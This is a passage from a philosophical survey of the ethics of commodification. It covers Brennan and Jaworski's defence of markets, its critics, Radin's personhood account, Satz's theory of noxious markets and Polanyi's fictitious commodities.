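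The charge of nostalgia is less damaging to Anderson. She asks which ways of valuing women and children fit a rich conception of human flourishing, and such a conception could condemn familiar practices as easily as new ones. But she needs to defend that conception to people who understand flourishing differently.

### Brennan and Jaworski's challenge

Brennan and Jaworski think the search for such a standard is unnecessary, because the sale itself never makes a transaction wrong. Their principle that people may do for money what they may do for free rests on a claim that Rondel quotes from *Markets without Limits*: "the market does not transform what were permissible acts into impermissible acts". They define a market broadly, as any voluntary exchange of goods or services for something of value.

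Their main target is what they call the semiotic objection, the claim that a sale is wrong because of what it communicates, such as disrespect for the good or for a relationship connected with it. They count an objection as semiotic only if it is independent of every other complaint, so a critic who says that sweatshops show disrespect because they exploit workers is objecting to the exploitation.

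*Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015) argues in three steps against the objection that selling certain things expresses disrespect. First, the meaning of a payment is a matter of convention. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, the paper reports, a husband is expected to give his wife money after sex, and failing to do so would be disrespectful. Elsewhere, people buy pets and love them, and collectors pay for paintings they revere. Second, conventions can do harm. If people see the sale of a kidney as an insult to human dignity, and this prevents a market that would save lives, patients die because of the convention. Third, a convention should be judged by its harms and benefits. If it does more harm than good, people should try to change it, and if it will not change, they may disregard it.

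Brennan and Jaworski deal with other objections mainly by redesigning the market. A public body can distribute organs by need, and a blood donor's "payment" can go to a charity. They blame the misuse of a market, such as citizens selling votes to a corrupt candidate, on the people involved and not on the market. They also address the charge that commerce makes people selfish or lowers quality. According to a favourable Cato Institute review, they observe that Mozart wrote piano concertos to fill concert halls and earn money, and that owners treat purchased animals better than free ones. The first example shows that payment is compatible with great art, which few critics deny. The second may reflect the kind of person who buys a pet rather than any effect of the price.

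The three-step argument is strong against a critic who relies on symbolism alone. If a social code can change and nothing else is wrong with the sale, the code is a poor reason to let someone die. But the cost-benefit test does not automatically favour markets. Rondel points out that it could equally require people to stop approving of a market they now accept, if that approval does harm. The test also needs a way of counting costs and benefits, which brings back the question Brennan and Jaworski hoped to avoid. Anderson argues that one can call a market more efficient than a gift system only if both deliver the same good. If payment changes the good, somebody has to decide what the change is worth before comparing the costs and benefits.

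### Whether anyone holds the view they attack

Several critics reply that Brennan and Jaworski have refuted a position that nobody defends. Taylor, in *Markets with Limits*, argues that almost nobody thinks there are goods people may give freely but never sell, and that probably nobody objects to a trade solely because of what it would communicate. Taylor (2020), in *Satz and Semiotics*, had already defended Satz against the claim that she makes this objection. Satz's Bible example supports Taylor, since it argues that selling a thing need not express a low opinion of it.

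Koplin makes a similar complaint and offers a positive account in place of the semiotic one. On his reading, market critics care about meaning because a change in meaning can damage human interests. Sandel opposes a trade in votes because it would undermine a kind of citizenship that he thinks people need to live well. Sandel and the philosopher David Archard worry that buying blood would displace a practice that builds solidarity between strangers. Anderson fears that commercial surrogacy encourages the emotional manipulation of surrogate mothers. None of these concerns is resolved by knowing that the Merina attach a different meaning to money.

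Koplin also thinks that Brennan and Jaworski put the burden of proof in the wrong place. They count even a museum prize with a symbolic payment of $24 as commodification, and they suggest that any good could have at least 2,187 kinds of market. Their opponents must then show that every one of these would be wrong in any society. Koplin replies that failing to rule out every design does not show that an acceptable one exists, let alone that anyone could run it. Most critics of kidney sales want to know whether a market would be acceptable in existing societies, and Koplin says that Brennan and Jaworski are simply more optimistic about this than their opponents.

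This reading makes the corruption objection easier to defend but also changes it. Sandel called the objection intrinsic, whereas Koplin's version depends on what markets do to people. On Koplin's version, much of the objection would disappear if a country bought blood and its citizens kept donating as generously as before. The reading also does not fit everything Sandel wrote. He said that a market in children would express the wrong way of valuing them even if the buyers treated them well, and Rondel regards his argument about bought Nobel Prizes as nearly a pure semiotic objection. Critics have therefore sometimes relied on meaning, although the best-known ones seldom relied on it alone.

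### Attitudes that do not depend on convention

Other replies agree that a sale can be wrong because of the attitude it involves, but deny that such attitudes are a matter of convention. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, distinguishes symbolising an attitude from embodying it. Someone who tells a cruel joke at his mother's expense disrespects her, even in a culture that reads such jokes as a sign of noble independence. Similarly, Layman says, a person who bids for a child at an auction may treat the child as the kind of thing that can have a price, whatever his neighbours take the bid to mean.

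If that is right, changing the code would not help. Layman's example is a proposed American market in which traders could have bet on terrorist attacks. If betting on other people's deaths is ugly, a society that grew used to it would be worse, and the bets would be no more innocent. Layman does not claim to have shown that such bets are wrong. He argues that Brennan and Jaworski must address how people should value a life or a child, and cannot dismiss the matter as one of symbols. Satz's examples still apply to this version of the objection, because a buyer can hold several attitudes at once. For example, a couple who pay an adoption agency may think of the fee as an expense while thinking of the child as their daughter.

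In *Can't Buy Me Love*, Sparks argues that every purchase, in every culture, expresses a preference. Admiration is a response to qualities that seem admirable, so money can buy only an imitation of it. When Brennan and Jaworski offered places in their book's acknowledgements for sale, Sparks thought he would not want that sort of acknowledgement. A person who keeps buying the imitation when the real thing is within reach shows that he prefers the imitation. If the real thing is worth more, his preference is mistaken, and changing the meaning of money would not correct it.

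Sparks says this applies only when the bought good resembles the given one and excludes it, and the given one is available without unreasonable difficulty. Votes meet these conditions best, since a politician who pays for a vote can't also receive it as a sign of approval, whereas someone who buys an acknowledgement can still earn another. But even the politician may value real approval and still prefer the certainty of winning. Sparks concedes this, then argues that society may express the wrong attitude by permitting the trade. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a society can permit a purchase without sharing the buyer's preference, as Satz's right to be crude implies.

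Rondel argues that Brennan and Jaworski mistakenly focus on what money means and say very little about what kidneys, votes or pregnancies mean. He imagines them defending lotteries in the same way, by pointing out that a lottery's meaning is conventional. Assigning sexual partners by lot would still be wrong because of what a sexual relationship is. He also doubts that the Merina example shows one good with two meanings, since respectful sex among the Merina may be a different good from what other societies call by that name.

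That doubt can weaken the corruption objection. If selling a good creates a different good, the sale does not degrade the original, and people can still enjoy the original wherever they continue to give it freely. A critic then has to show that the bought version displaces the freely given one or makes it harder to obtain.

### The versions that survive

Lis-Clarke (2026), in *Money, markets and meaning*, gives the most systematic recent defence of objections based on the meaning of goods. He divides them into four kinds and asks what each would have to establish. He argues that whether each objection succeeds depends on the good, the design of the market and the alternatives to it. The examples in the table come from the wider debate.

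| Version | What a critic has to show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual error | The nature of the good makes it impossible to buy | Friendship |
| Transformation | The good persists after a sale in a worse form, the two forms are in some way incompatible, and there is moral reason to prevent or condemn the change | University places sold to donors |
| Bad attitude | Trade has a significant tendency to produce a wrong attitude, or it communicates one in a way that does harm or breaches a duty | An auction of children |
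| Crowding out | Trade makes a better way of valuing the good unavailable to the people who trade or to others | Blood donation |

The first version is sound, but Brennan and Jaworski can accept it without giving up their principle, because if nobody can buy a friend, there is no sale to forbid. They also win the argument over pure symbolism. Lis-Clarke accepts that the meaning of money varies between cultures, and he keeps the communicative form of the bad-attitude objection only where the message has harmful effects or infringes a duty within a particular society. In that form the objection is no longer independent of other complaints, so Brennan and Jaworski would not call it semiotic, and they could admit that it succeeds without giving up their argument against semiotic objections.

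The transformation and crowding-out versions remain defensible as claims about what happens when a market opens. Lis-Clarke accepts that commercial and non-commercial ways of valuing a good sometimes coexist and sometimes even support each other, so a critic needs evidence that one displaces the other. The critic's case is strongest when the motive is part of the good and a sale leaves less room for the original motive. A university can quietly sell a few places while people still admire its graduates, but if it sold most of them, a place would no longer be a sign of merit for anyone. Regulation can keep the number small, which supports Brennan and Jaworski's emphasis on market design, but it does so by limiting the market to protect the good, as their opponents wanted.

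On Layman's claim about embodied attitudes, a sale could be wrong even if it has no bad effects and communicates nothing objectionable. The claim is most convincing for children, because nearly everyone accepts that adults owe a child more than they owe a purchase. It is much less secure for kidneys. A sale does not spoil the organ, which works whether or not anyone paid for it. A critic who wants more than a fairness objection can try to show that payment would displace donation or change how people regard the bodies of the poor, both empirical claims. Otherwise she has to argue that organs are not the kind of thing that should have a price, and persuade people who think of a kidney as theirs to sell.

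## Market-inalienability and personhood

Someone who says that a kidney is hers to sell already thinks of it as an object she owns, separate from herself. Radin begins her 1987 article with that way of thinking. She argues that some attributes, relationships and possessions are part of who a person is, and that treating them as goods with a price does harm even if nobody sells them. This is her case for market-inalienability, though she also argues that it does not always justify a ban.

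### Fungible and personal property

Property is fungible when its owner loses nothing by exchanging it for money or for another object of equal value. A landlord who holds a block of flats as an investment can sell it and buy another without being worse off. If a tenant who has lived in one of those flats for thirty years had to move, she would lose something that an equivalent flat could not replace. Her home is personal property because it has become bound up with who she is. The legal scholar Stephen Schnably notes in *Property and Pragmatism* (1993) that Radin used this contrast to defend rent control.

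Strong attachment makes a thing personal only if the attachment fits a sound conception of human flourishing. Otherwise, the category would include anything that people value well above its market price. Radin approves of people's attachment to their homes because it gives them a stable setting in which to develop. She disapproves of a robber baron's attachment to his business empire because he has made himself into someone who mainly wants power over others. She offers no formula for telling such cases apart and says that each needs a moral judgement.

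Bodily integrity, character, friendships and moral commitments are closer to the person than a home is. Radin thinks it is misleading to call bodily integrity property of any kind, because people can be separated from what they own and remain the same people.

Radin's reasoning depends on what she calls contextuality, the idea that people become who they are through their relations with the people and things around them. If so, someone who lost all of these would not be the same person afterwards, even if she were compensated. Treating them as fungible assumes that a person is a bare owner who would still exist after selling everything distinctive about herself. Radin thinks this view conflicts with the belief that each person is unique, because it gives every trait a money equivalent that can be traded off against someone else's traits.

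Radin's idea of contextuality also lets her answer the charge of paternalism. If freedom includes developing as a person, and people need certain relationships and surroundings for that, a law that keeps these off the market can increase freedom. A libertarian can agree that people are shaped by their surroundings, however, and still hold that they are entitled to decide for themselves which parts of those surroundings to sell.

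### Market language as commodification

Radin's central example is Richard Posner's argument that the law should prevent rape because doing so protects the marriage market and secures "property rights in women's persons". His conclusion is uncontroversial, but Radin counts his reasoning as commodification in her broad sense because he thinks of bodily integrity as an owned object with a price.

Analysts who weigh a rape victim's loss against the rapist's gain may underestimate what the victim suffers, but better analysis could correct that. Radin's deeper objection is that the weighing assumes the rapist's gain is worth counting. Suppose an analyst values the victim's loss at $500,000 and the rapist's gain at $5,000. The analyst would condemn the rape, but a large enough gain would reverse that judgment. Someone who regards bodily integrity as part of the person would not count the gain at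 all. Both think the rape is wrong, but they disagree about whether any gain could make it acceptable, so Radin is right that they have not really reached the same conclusion.

It is harder to show that describing something in market terms harms it. Radin draws on the philosophical view that facts depend partly on the theories and values through which people understand them. Harvard's teaching page *Economic Analysis Leads to Commodification* reproduces part of her article, including her account of an earlier version in Georg Lukács. Lukács, a Marxist philosopher, thought the calculating habits of capitalist production had spread to every part of intellectual and social life.

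Radin also uses the example of work to describe two more specific harms. Workers who come to see their labour as a commodity separate their daily lives from their sense of who they are. Workers who reject that view are alienated from the people who hold it, because they feel those people do not see them as whole persons. The first harm is a psychological prediction, for which Radin offers little evidence. The second does not depend on any theory about language, because simply knowing that one's employer thinks this way is hurtful.

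Putting a price on something also does not have this effect in some ordinary cases. Courts award damages for a lost leg, and a claimant can accept the money without believing that it makes up for the loss. Radin observes that many people value their homes and their work for reasons other than money, although both have a market price. A more defensible claim is that market language does harm when it crowds out every other way of thinking about a thing. Radin's conclusion is about market rhetoric as "the sole rhetoric of human affairs", which leaves open whether a government does damage when it puts a money value on lives in a budget. Her 1996 book, *Contested Commodities*, kept this emphasis on language, and a 1998 review described it as a treatise on market rhetoric, not markets.

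### The domino argument

The fact that something is personal does not by itself mean the law should ban its sale. Radin considers the argument that some sales, such as selling oneself into slavery, should be banned as a precaution because they reliably indicate coercion. But if poverty drives people to sell, a ban also deprives them of the money. She rejects the idea that selling is bad in itself, because that would condemn the sale of nuts and bolts as well as the sale of love.

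According to the domino argument, permitting some people to sell a good changes it for those who do not. Its two premises are that people ought to be able to have the good in an unsold form and that the sold and unsold forms cannot coexist. If both are true, one can answer the liberal who asks why people may not choose for themselves whether to sell. For example, where nobody can sell blood, a donor gives a stranger health or even life. Once a pint has a market price of $50, the argument goes, her gift is equivalent to giving $50, and she is less inclined to give.

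Radin does not think the second premise holds in general, because it assumes that people naturally think about everything in terms of money. She would ask of each good how important the unsold form is and how likely a market is to destroy it. *Markets, Repugnance, and Externalities* is more sceptical, arguing that critics of markets have produced no evidence for the harms they predict, even though laws have varied widely between places and over time. It also argues that people tend to arrange controversial exchanges in ways that reinforce their values and relationships. The simplest version of the domino argument is implausible for sex, since prostitution is very old and unpaid intimacy has survived it. But an openly advertised industry might have effects that scattered sales did not, and this possibility matters more to Radin's proposals.

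Radin finds the domino argument most convincing for babies. Buyers would pay more or less according to a baby's sex, eye colour, height and predicted IQ. Everyone has these traits, so even parents who would never sell a child might find themselves estimating what theirs was worth, and children might do the same. Radin accepts that buyers could in theory pay for a baby and still love it as parents should, but she thinks the risk is too great. She would object even without a domino effect, because she believes that thinking of any child in market terms wrongs that child. Parents may still give a child up for adoption, since they can do that without treating the child as a commodity.

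### The double bind

Radin thinks nothing important to personhood would be for sale in an ideal world. But many of the people who now want to sell such things are poor, and she calls their situation a double bind because both a ban and a market can harm them.

A woman who can't support her children on her wages as a cleaner might consider prostitution. If the law forbids it, she must either stay in a situation she considers worse or sell sex illegally, with the dangers of a black market. If the law permits it, she can earn more for food, housing and medical care. But a legal trade may reinforce the subordination of women, and she may suffer from having to separate her sense of herself from her work and is likely to face social disapproval. Radin adds that legalisation could hurt poor women who never sell sex, because others might blame them for not doing so to feed their families.

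Those who favour permission also reply that keeping women's sexuality off the market does not by itself make women equal, and may preserve an older order in which men trade and women depend on them. Radin takes this seriously. She also thinks arguing over whether poverty amounts to coercion is a distraction, because even if a woman chooses freely, a ban can leave her worse off and permission can still damage her.

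Radin concludes that a just society would redistribute wealth and power to change the circumstances that create the dilemma. Redistribution takes time, and the law needs some rule for prostitution in the meantime. She points out that a ban might mainly benefit people comfortable enough to worry about the general quality of life, while harming poor women. She does not think this settles the matter, because she believes commodification eventually threatens everyone's personhood, including that of the poor.

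### Incomplete commodification

Radin manages the double bind through incomplete commodification, which allows a sale under rules that protect the non-market side of the good. Money may change hands in a relationship that also means something else to the people in it, and society can recognise that meaning by regulating the trade. The table shows what Radin proposes for three contested commodities, including both the rule she prefers for surrogacy and an alternative she considers.

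| Good | What the law would allow | What it would forbid or refuse to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Individuals selling sexual services | Brokers (pimps), recruitment and probably advertising |
| Surrogacy, preferred rule | Unpaid surrogacy, perhaps with reasonable expenses | Payment beyond expenses |
| Surrogacy, alternative rule | Paid surrogacy between willing parties | Forcing a surrogate to go through with the agreement if she changes her mind |
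| Babies | Giving a child up for adoption | Any sale |

Under the alternative rule, a surrogate could choose abortion or keep the baby after the birth. A couple who changed their minds would not have to raise the child, but they would have to provide for its future if nobody else wanted it.

The rules for prostitution address the two sides of the dilemma separately. Decriminalisation protects the woman who sells sex, while the limits on brokers and advertising are meant to stop an organised industry from changing how everyone else thinks about sex. These aims can conflict. A ban on brokers might catch an assistant whom a woman pays to screen dangerous clients, and a ban on advertising might push her to look for clients on the street. The rules can therefore recreate the double bind, so lawmakers need evidence of how each one affects sellers.

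Surrogacy is harder because it produces a child who never agreed to anything. Radin also questions the Baby M trial court's view that a surrogate sells only a service. People call it baby-selling when a mother takes money to give up a child for adoption. If they see only a service when the buyer is the genetic father, Radin suspects that they already regard the baby as his. On this view, women are interchangeable means of continuing a man's family line.

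Radin acknowledges drawbacks to her preference for unpaid surrogacy. There would probably be too few volunteers, and some poor women might pretend to be altruistic because living on an expense allowance was better than their other options. A rule against full payment makes the double bind worse for these women.

### Shared ideals and their critics

Schnably supports much of Radin's project, including her attack on the economic analysis of law, but he objects to where she gets her standard of flourishing. She draws it from values she thinks her society already shares, instead of from a timeless theory of human nature. Schnably argues that there is often no consensus, and that appealing to one makes disputed questions about what people are and should be look settled and hides the power involved in settling them. He thinks this gives her theory a conservative bias, despite its progressive aims.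 He also criticises her for treating commodification as an absolute power.

Radin questions some of the attachments that people value. In discussing surrogacy, she suggests that many couples' deep attachment to men's genetic lineage may be a product of gender ideology. But if she can reject that attachment and approve of the attachment to a home, her standard must come from something other than consensus. Dworkin made a similar point against Walzer. Radin says that the conception of flourishing must develop through continuing debate. This is reasonable, but it gives lawmakers little guidance while people still disagree.

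*The Double Bind Revisited* (2025) groups Radin with Walzer, Anderson, Sandel and Satz, and argues that the leading arguments against commodification fail to justify the bans their supporters want, especially on markets involving the body. This objection affects Radin's views on surrogacy and baby-selling more than her view on prostitution, where she wants to remove criminal penalties.

In a later restatement, *From Babyselling to Boilerplate* (2017), Radin finds both Walzer's idea of desperate exchanges and Sandel's idea of corruption unsatisfactory. She returns to baby-selling, which she now thinks would be more accurately called "purchased adoption", and extends market-inalienability to the standard fine print in which consumers routinely waive legal rights. Bertrand (2018), in *Beyond Commodification*, describes the concern as being that such contracts commodify basic rights invisibly.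 Most consumers have no personal attachment to the right to take a company to court, so the distinction between fungible and personal property explains little here. Radin objects to these waivers because she thinks some rights should remain in the care of the political community and not be traded.

The legal theorist Hanoch Dagan (2018), in *Markets for Self-Authorship*, uses incomplete commodification without relying on Radin's full account of the person. He argues that markets are valuable mainly because they help people write their own life stories, by letting them leave a job, a place or a relationship and enlist others in their plans. Satisfying preferences matters as a means to that end, so the law should not support transactions that destroy people's ability to direct their lives.

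Dagan applies this to jobs in which employers treat workers as interchangeable parts. Taking such work entirely out of the market is not feasible, but the law can give workers a say in workplace decisions, through unions or other means. Unlike Anderson, he does not think market relations have to be impersonal, so he regards this as a way of improving the market.

Dagan's argument is harder for supporters of free markets to dismiss because it uses their own appeal to freedom. It is also narrower than Radin's. If a woman with good alternatives sells sex on her own terms, Dagan's theory gives no obvious reason to object, whereas Radin could still worry about the effect on how people understand sex. Dagan does not entirely escape the double bind either. He allows that degrading work may sometimes be legitimate, chiefly when one generation takes it on so that the next has the means to live freely.

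## Noxious markets and equal standing

Radin judges a sale by how it affects a person's sense of who she is, and Dagan by whether it leaves people able to direct their own lives. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Satz (2010) asks how a sale affects people's standing towards one another. She thinks the worst markets undermine the conditions people need to deal with each other as equals, and that this has little to do with the meaning of the goods. Two people have equal standing, in her sense, when each regards the other as entitled to make claims, each can press a claim without begging or needing the other's permission, and neither can push the other around. Equal standing requires legal rights and particular resources, such as an education.

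Markets can promote equal standing. Adam Smith observed that they free workers from dependence on one powerful lord, because someone with a thousand customers need not obey any of them. But Smith also worried about the labour market. Unlike apples, which stay the same when people sell them, workers are changed by the work they do. Smith thought that a man who spends his life repeating a few simple operations loses the ability to judge his country's interests.

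### The four parameters

In the chapter *Noxious Markets*, Satz uses four parameters to distinguish noxious markets from ordinary ones: two for the condition of the people who trade and two for the results. A high score on even one can make a market noxious.

| Parameter | What raises the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | People do not understand what they are agreeing to, or someone else trades on their behalf | A corrupt government accepts toxic waste for money, and the people who live near the dump have no say |
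| Extreme vulnerability | One side is desperate, needs the good far more than the other, or has very few suppliers to choose from | A destitute family sells its land for a fraction of its value |
| Extreme harm to individuals | The market leaves someone's basic interests unmet | The price of grain rises until poor households starve |
| Extreme harm to society | The market makes people servile or undermines democratic government | Citizens sell their votes |

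Satz defines extreme harm using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. Welfare interests concern a person's overall good, and agency interests concern her part in deciding matters that affect it. A kind dictator could satisfy people's welfare interests while ignoring their agency interests. Basic interests are the minimum of each that a decent life requires, and a harm is extreme if it leaves someone below that minimum.

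Much of this scheme comes from the economist Ravi Kanbur. In *On Obnoxious Markets* (2001), he tried to explain public outrage at some markets while staying as close as possible to standard welfare economics. He used three parameters: how extreme the outcomes are, how weak the agency of those affected is, and how unequal the parties are. For Kanbur, an outcome is extreme if it makes someone destitute. A poor man may therefore suffer an extreme outcome when a local trader overcharges him by a few dollars, while a billionaire who loses millions on the stock market does not. Kanbur gave trade in body parts, toxic waste and child prostitution high scores on all three parameters. Blood scored high only on inequality, and soft drugs on none.

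Satz's main addition to Kanbur's framework is harm to society. Kanbur admitted that his framework did not fully explain people's revulsion at child prostitution, and he mentioned Satz's work on democracy as another approach.

Satz also draws on the economist James Tobin, who used the term "general egalitarians" for people who would redistribute income and then leave the distribution of goods to markets. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand 2003) describes Tobin's own programme, which went further by pairing cash transfers to the poor with an equal, non-market distribution of certain essential goods. Satz defends this kind of provision because cash cannot replace some goods. A woman who never went to school may welcome a large cheque, but it won't give her the education she needs to be a competent juror.

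A minimum supply is sometimes enough, but Satz argues that equal shares may matter too, because officials who can buy private schooling for their own children may find it easier to cut school funding for other children. She cites a similar point by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff about the *Titanic*, that a captain with a guaranteed place in a lifeboat may steer a riskier course.

### Child labour

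Child labour can score high on all four parameters. Young children cannot judge the terms of their work, and the parents who agree to it for them may know nobody who has benefited from school. The family is usually close to destitution. A child who works instead of learning to read may never be able to exercise her agency fully as an adult. Satz argues that if many children grow up this way, they can form a servile caste whose members cannot demand their rights.

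Economists who oppose a ban reply that poor families need the money. Satz answers that sending a child to work may be best for one family, given what other families do, but bad for all of them if they all do it. Suppose each family needs $10 a day, and parents send a child to work only if they cannot earn that much themselves. If no children work, the adult wage is $10. If all of them work, the extra labour drives the adult wage down to $7, and each child earns the missing $3. A family that withdraws its child alone will go hungry, but if a ban removes every child from work, the adult wage returns to $10 and no family needs a child's income. Satz does not claim to know whether wages would rise this much in the poorest countries, and she does not call for an immediate ban on all child labour.

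She judges child labour by whether it protects a child's basic interests, rather than their best interests, because people disagree about what is best for a child and because parents' interests count too. A newspaper round after school can leave basic interests intact and even teach useful skills, whereas prostitution and bondage destroy those interests. In both cases someone is buying a child's time, so the nature of the good cannot explain the difference.

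In most years, for example, people buy and sell rice without any moral concern. Satz reports that during a famine in Bangladesh, its price rose beyond what the poor could pay, while richer households were protected because their tenants paid rent in rice. She concludes that markets in credit or housing may turn out to be more objectionable than markets in sex.

### Bonded labour

A bonded labourer must work for a creditor until he has repaid a loan. The arrangement often begins with a voluntary agreement, though many people think of it as a form of slavery. A landless worker earns too little at harvest time to last through the lean months, and his only security for a loan is his future work. A landlord lends him money and deducts the repayments from his harvest wages. Both may judge themselves better off, so the contract can count as a Pareto improvement. Satz says that the libertarian philosopher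 Robert Nozick would also have to permit it, since he thought freedom of contract included the right to sell oneself into slavery.

In practice, the worker is vulnerable because he would starve if he didn't borrow, and his agency is weak because he often cannot read the contract or calculate the debt. Satz mentions interest of 20 percent a month. At that rate, if he repays nothing and the interest compounds, a debt of $100 grows to about $890 in a year. Satz says that agricultural workers in India and Pakistan rarely clear such debts in their lifetimes, and that when they die their children take their place. While he is in debt, the worker has to answer to his employer day and night, even at home.

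The harder case is an educated adult who is not poor and wants to bind himself to an employer for life. Satz would still not allow it, because she thinks people have a basic interest in keeping some decisions for themselves and that a society suffers when its members become servile. A libertarian may answer that choosing a master is also a decision. Satz also argues that nobody can predict what he will need in twenty years, and that someone who has given up the right to leave has no protection if things go badly. This argument does not depend on valuing independence. It is a good argument against lifetime contracts without an exit, but a weak one against letting a well-informed adult bind himself for a year.

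### Votes

Tobin remarked that any good graduate student in economics could prove that buying and selling votes would benefit both buyers and sellers. Suppose 101 people are voting on a law that would give one of them $10,000 and cost each of the others $200. He needs 51 votes, so he buys 50 at $50 each. Each seller reasons that her vote probably won't decide the result, so she may as well take the money. The law passes. The buyer is $7,500 better off, each seller has lost $150 overall, and the 50 people who didn't sell have each lost $200. Each sale looked worthwhile to both parties, but the community as a whole is $10,000 worse off.

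An economist could describe this as a harm to third parties combined with a failure of coordination. Satz has two objections that would apply even if the buyer had chosen a good law. First, citizens in a democracy are supposed to govern themselves together as equals. The poor would be much more likely than the rich to sell their votes, so a market in votes would give the rich power over them. The secret ballot helps prevent such a market because a buyer cannot check how a seller voted. Second, on a more demanding view of democracy, people vote after deliberating together about the common good, and someone who sells her vote treats it as a private possession.

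In a later essay, *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, Satz (2023) removes poverty from the vote-selling example. She argues that trade in votes would distort the norm of one person, one vote even if buyers and sellers were well informed and had equal market power. She adds that voters do not fully own their votes as individuals. The consent of the buyer and seller is therefore not enough, because everyone else has a stake in the rule that gives each citizen an equal say.

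Satz wrote in 2010 that nobody defended the outright sale of votes, but Brennan and Jaworski have since defended it. They would deny that a vote belongs partly to the community, and Satz needs an argument about what democracy is to persuade them. Her second objection to vote sales also relies on a view of what voting is for, which brings her closer to Sandel than her criticism of him suggests. Her first objection avoids relying on such a view, but it is weaker where incomes are nearly equal.

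### Choosing a remedy

A high score on one of the parameters does not by itself justify banning a market, because a ban can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. The parameters are more useful for identifying what needs to change. Kanbur recommends safety nets where outcomes are extreme, information where agency is weak, and redistribution where the parties are unequal. Satz agrees that the remedy should address the specific problem, but she would ban markets that are incompatible with equal status.

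For child labour she combines these approaches. She would unconditionally prohibit child prostitution, child bondage and the use of children as soldiers. Other work may have to continue for a time, with limits on hours so that children can attend school. She also favours credit for poor families and payments like those of a Mexican government programme, which gave cash to mothers whose children went to school. A ban alone would not help girls who do housework at home instead of attending school and so are missing from the labour statistics.

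A state can do more about bonded labour than permit or forbid it, and Satz lists eight possible responses. They range from guaranteeing the labourer an income or another job while refusing to enforce the contract, to jailing a worker who defaults. The state can also prosecute the landlord, cap the interest, or let the lender recover the debt from wages the worker earns elsewhere. By contrast, Satz supports a ban on trading votes, because redistribution and better information would not remove the fault she finds in it.

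### Thresholds and market failure

Satz acknowledges that she gives no exact thresholds and that people will disagree about how to weigh the parameters. Even one person can have trouble scoring a market consistently. Kanbur describes considerable inequality between the suppliers and buyers of hard drugs, but gives that market a low score for inequality in his table.

Brouwer (2014), in *Discussing Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, asks whether weak agency and vulnerability can make a market noxious on their own. Many people who buy fast food know little about its long-term risks, and some people who buy fruit are very poor, but few think either market is noxious. Brouwer reports that the philosopher Rutger Claassen suggests these conditions matter only when they lead to extreme harm. Satz offers counterexamples, such as products marketed to young children and products that rely on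 deception, which she finds troubling even when nobody suffers serious harm. But Brouwer says she gives no rule for distinguishing these cases from fast food.

The lack of thresholds also affects her conclusions about schools. In 2010 she wrote that a public right to education was in theory compatible with private schools. By 2023 she accepted that her argument suggested banning them, because they divide children by class and no parent can end that division alone. Someone who shares her ideal of equal standing could reasonably accept either conclusion.

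Another objection is that the parameters only rename familiar market failures. Weak agency often means poor information, and economists call harm to outsiders an externality. Satz grants much of this overlap. She replies that economists usually try to make a failing market work better, but that even an ideal market in votes, which has no such failure, is objectionable. An economist could count the loss of equal standing as another external cost, but would then have to say how large a payment would make up for it. Satz holds that citizens are entitled to equal standing whatever others would pay to take it away.

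Some objections fall outside all four parameters, such as Satz's examples of objections to selling a supermodel's eggs or a Nobel laureate's sperm, or to sales that offend someone's religion. She replies that she deliberately relies on concerns that citizens with different ways of life can share. This is a good reason not to write every moral objection into law, but it does not show that these objections are mistaken.

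### Judging a market by its results

Two of Satz's parameters require that one can identify the effects of a particular market. Semrau (2024), in *Are Markets Amenable to Consequentialist Evaluation?*, argues that this is impossible in principle, because markets produce their effects together. Satz blames the market in conflict diamonds for prolonging civil wars. But diamond sales prolong wars only because the sellers use the money to buy weapons, so it seems arbitrary to blame the diamond market alone.

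Semrau argues that comparing the world with a market to the world without it can miss the market's harm, because closing one market changes others. Suppose that if brothels closed, their customers would turn to pornography, and if pornography disappeared, its viewers would go to brothels. Closing either market might then leave the status of women just as low as before. The comparison would imply that neither market does any harm, even if the two together are responsible for all the harm.

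Semrau's argument is strongest against attempts to assign each market a share of the harm. Satz can accept that several markets contribute to one harm, as smoking and asbestos can both contribute to one case of cancer. Counting the harm under each market is a mistake only if someone then adds up the totals. Semrau also accepts that we can judge the likely effects of introducing, regulating or closing a market, which is what Satz needs to do to choose a remedy. The objection is weakest against her argument about votes, because a market in votes gives some people more than one vote whatever happens in other markets.

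A more practical difficulty is predicting the effects of a market that does not yet exist. Brouwer reports the philosopher Hillel Steiner's view that nobody can judge such a market morally. He rejects it because people might then have to suffer foreseeable harm before the law could act. He also notes that almost any market would look noxious without regulation. Cars kill people, for example, and drivers depend on strangers whose skill they cannot check, but traffic laws and driving tests make the trade in cars acceptable. A proposal for a new market therefore needs to specify the market's rules before anyone can judge how noxious it would be. Where a similar market already exists, Brouwer wants evidence from it, and he criticises Satz for arguing that prostitution reinforces stereotypes of women when she has not checked what happened in countries where it is legal.

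## Fictitious commodities and the reaction against market society

Semrau objected to Satz that markets produce their effects together, so nobody can say how much harm any one of them does. This objection does not affect critics of the market system as a whole, such as the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that nineteenth-century Europe tried to run society through one connected system of markets, and that people had to restrain that system to survive it. He thought the danger lay in letting price alone decide what happens to workers, land and credit. His argument does not imply that it is wrong for a worker to take a wage, a farmer to rent a field or a mill owner to borrow at interest.

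Polanyi could therefore be right about the market system even if Brennan and Jaworski are right that people may sell whatever they may give away. The remedies also differ. A critic of kidney sales wants to block or regulate one kind of exchange, whereas Polanyi's argument supports measures such as unemployment benefit and central banking, which leave people free to trade but make them less dependent on the price they can get.

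### Labour, land and money

In the chapter *The Self-Regulating Market and the Fictitious Commodities*, Polanyi defines commodities as objects produced for sale on a market. Labour, land and money do not fit this definition. Labour is human activity, which nobody can separate from the rest of a person's life. Land is another name for nature, which people did not make. Money is a token of purchasing power, usually created through banks or state finance. Polanyi calls all three fictitious commodities because a market economy has to treat them as if they were produced for sale.

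Polanyi thinks the factory system made it necessary to treat labour, land and money as if they were commodities. A merchant who supplied wool to cottagers lost little when trade stopped, because he had no expensive plant standing idle. Once production required costly, specialised machines, owners would invest only if they could count on a steady supply of workers, materials and credit. In a commercial society, they could get these only by buying them.

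The problem is clearest with labour. When demand for coats falls, the price drops, and tailors make fewer and can store the ones they do not sell. Wages also drop when demand for weavers falls, but the number of weavers stays the same. Weavers cannot store the work they do not sell, and they still have to eat. Low wages may even increase the supply of labour if families send their children to work to replace the lost income, as in Satz's account of child labour. Using, moving or laying off labour power also means doing the same to the person it belongs to.

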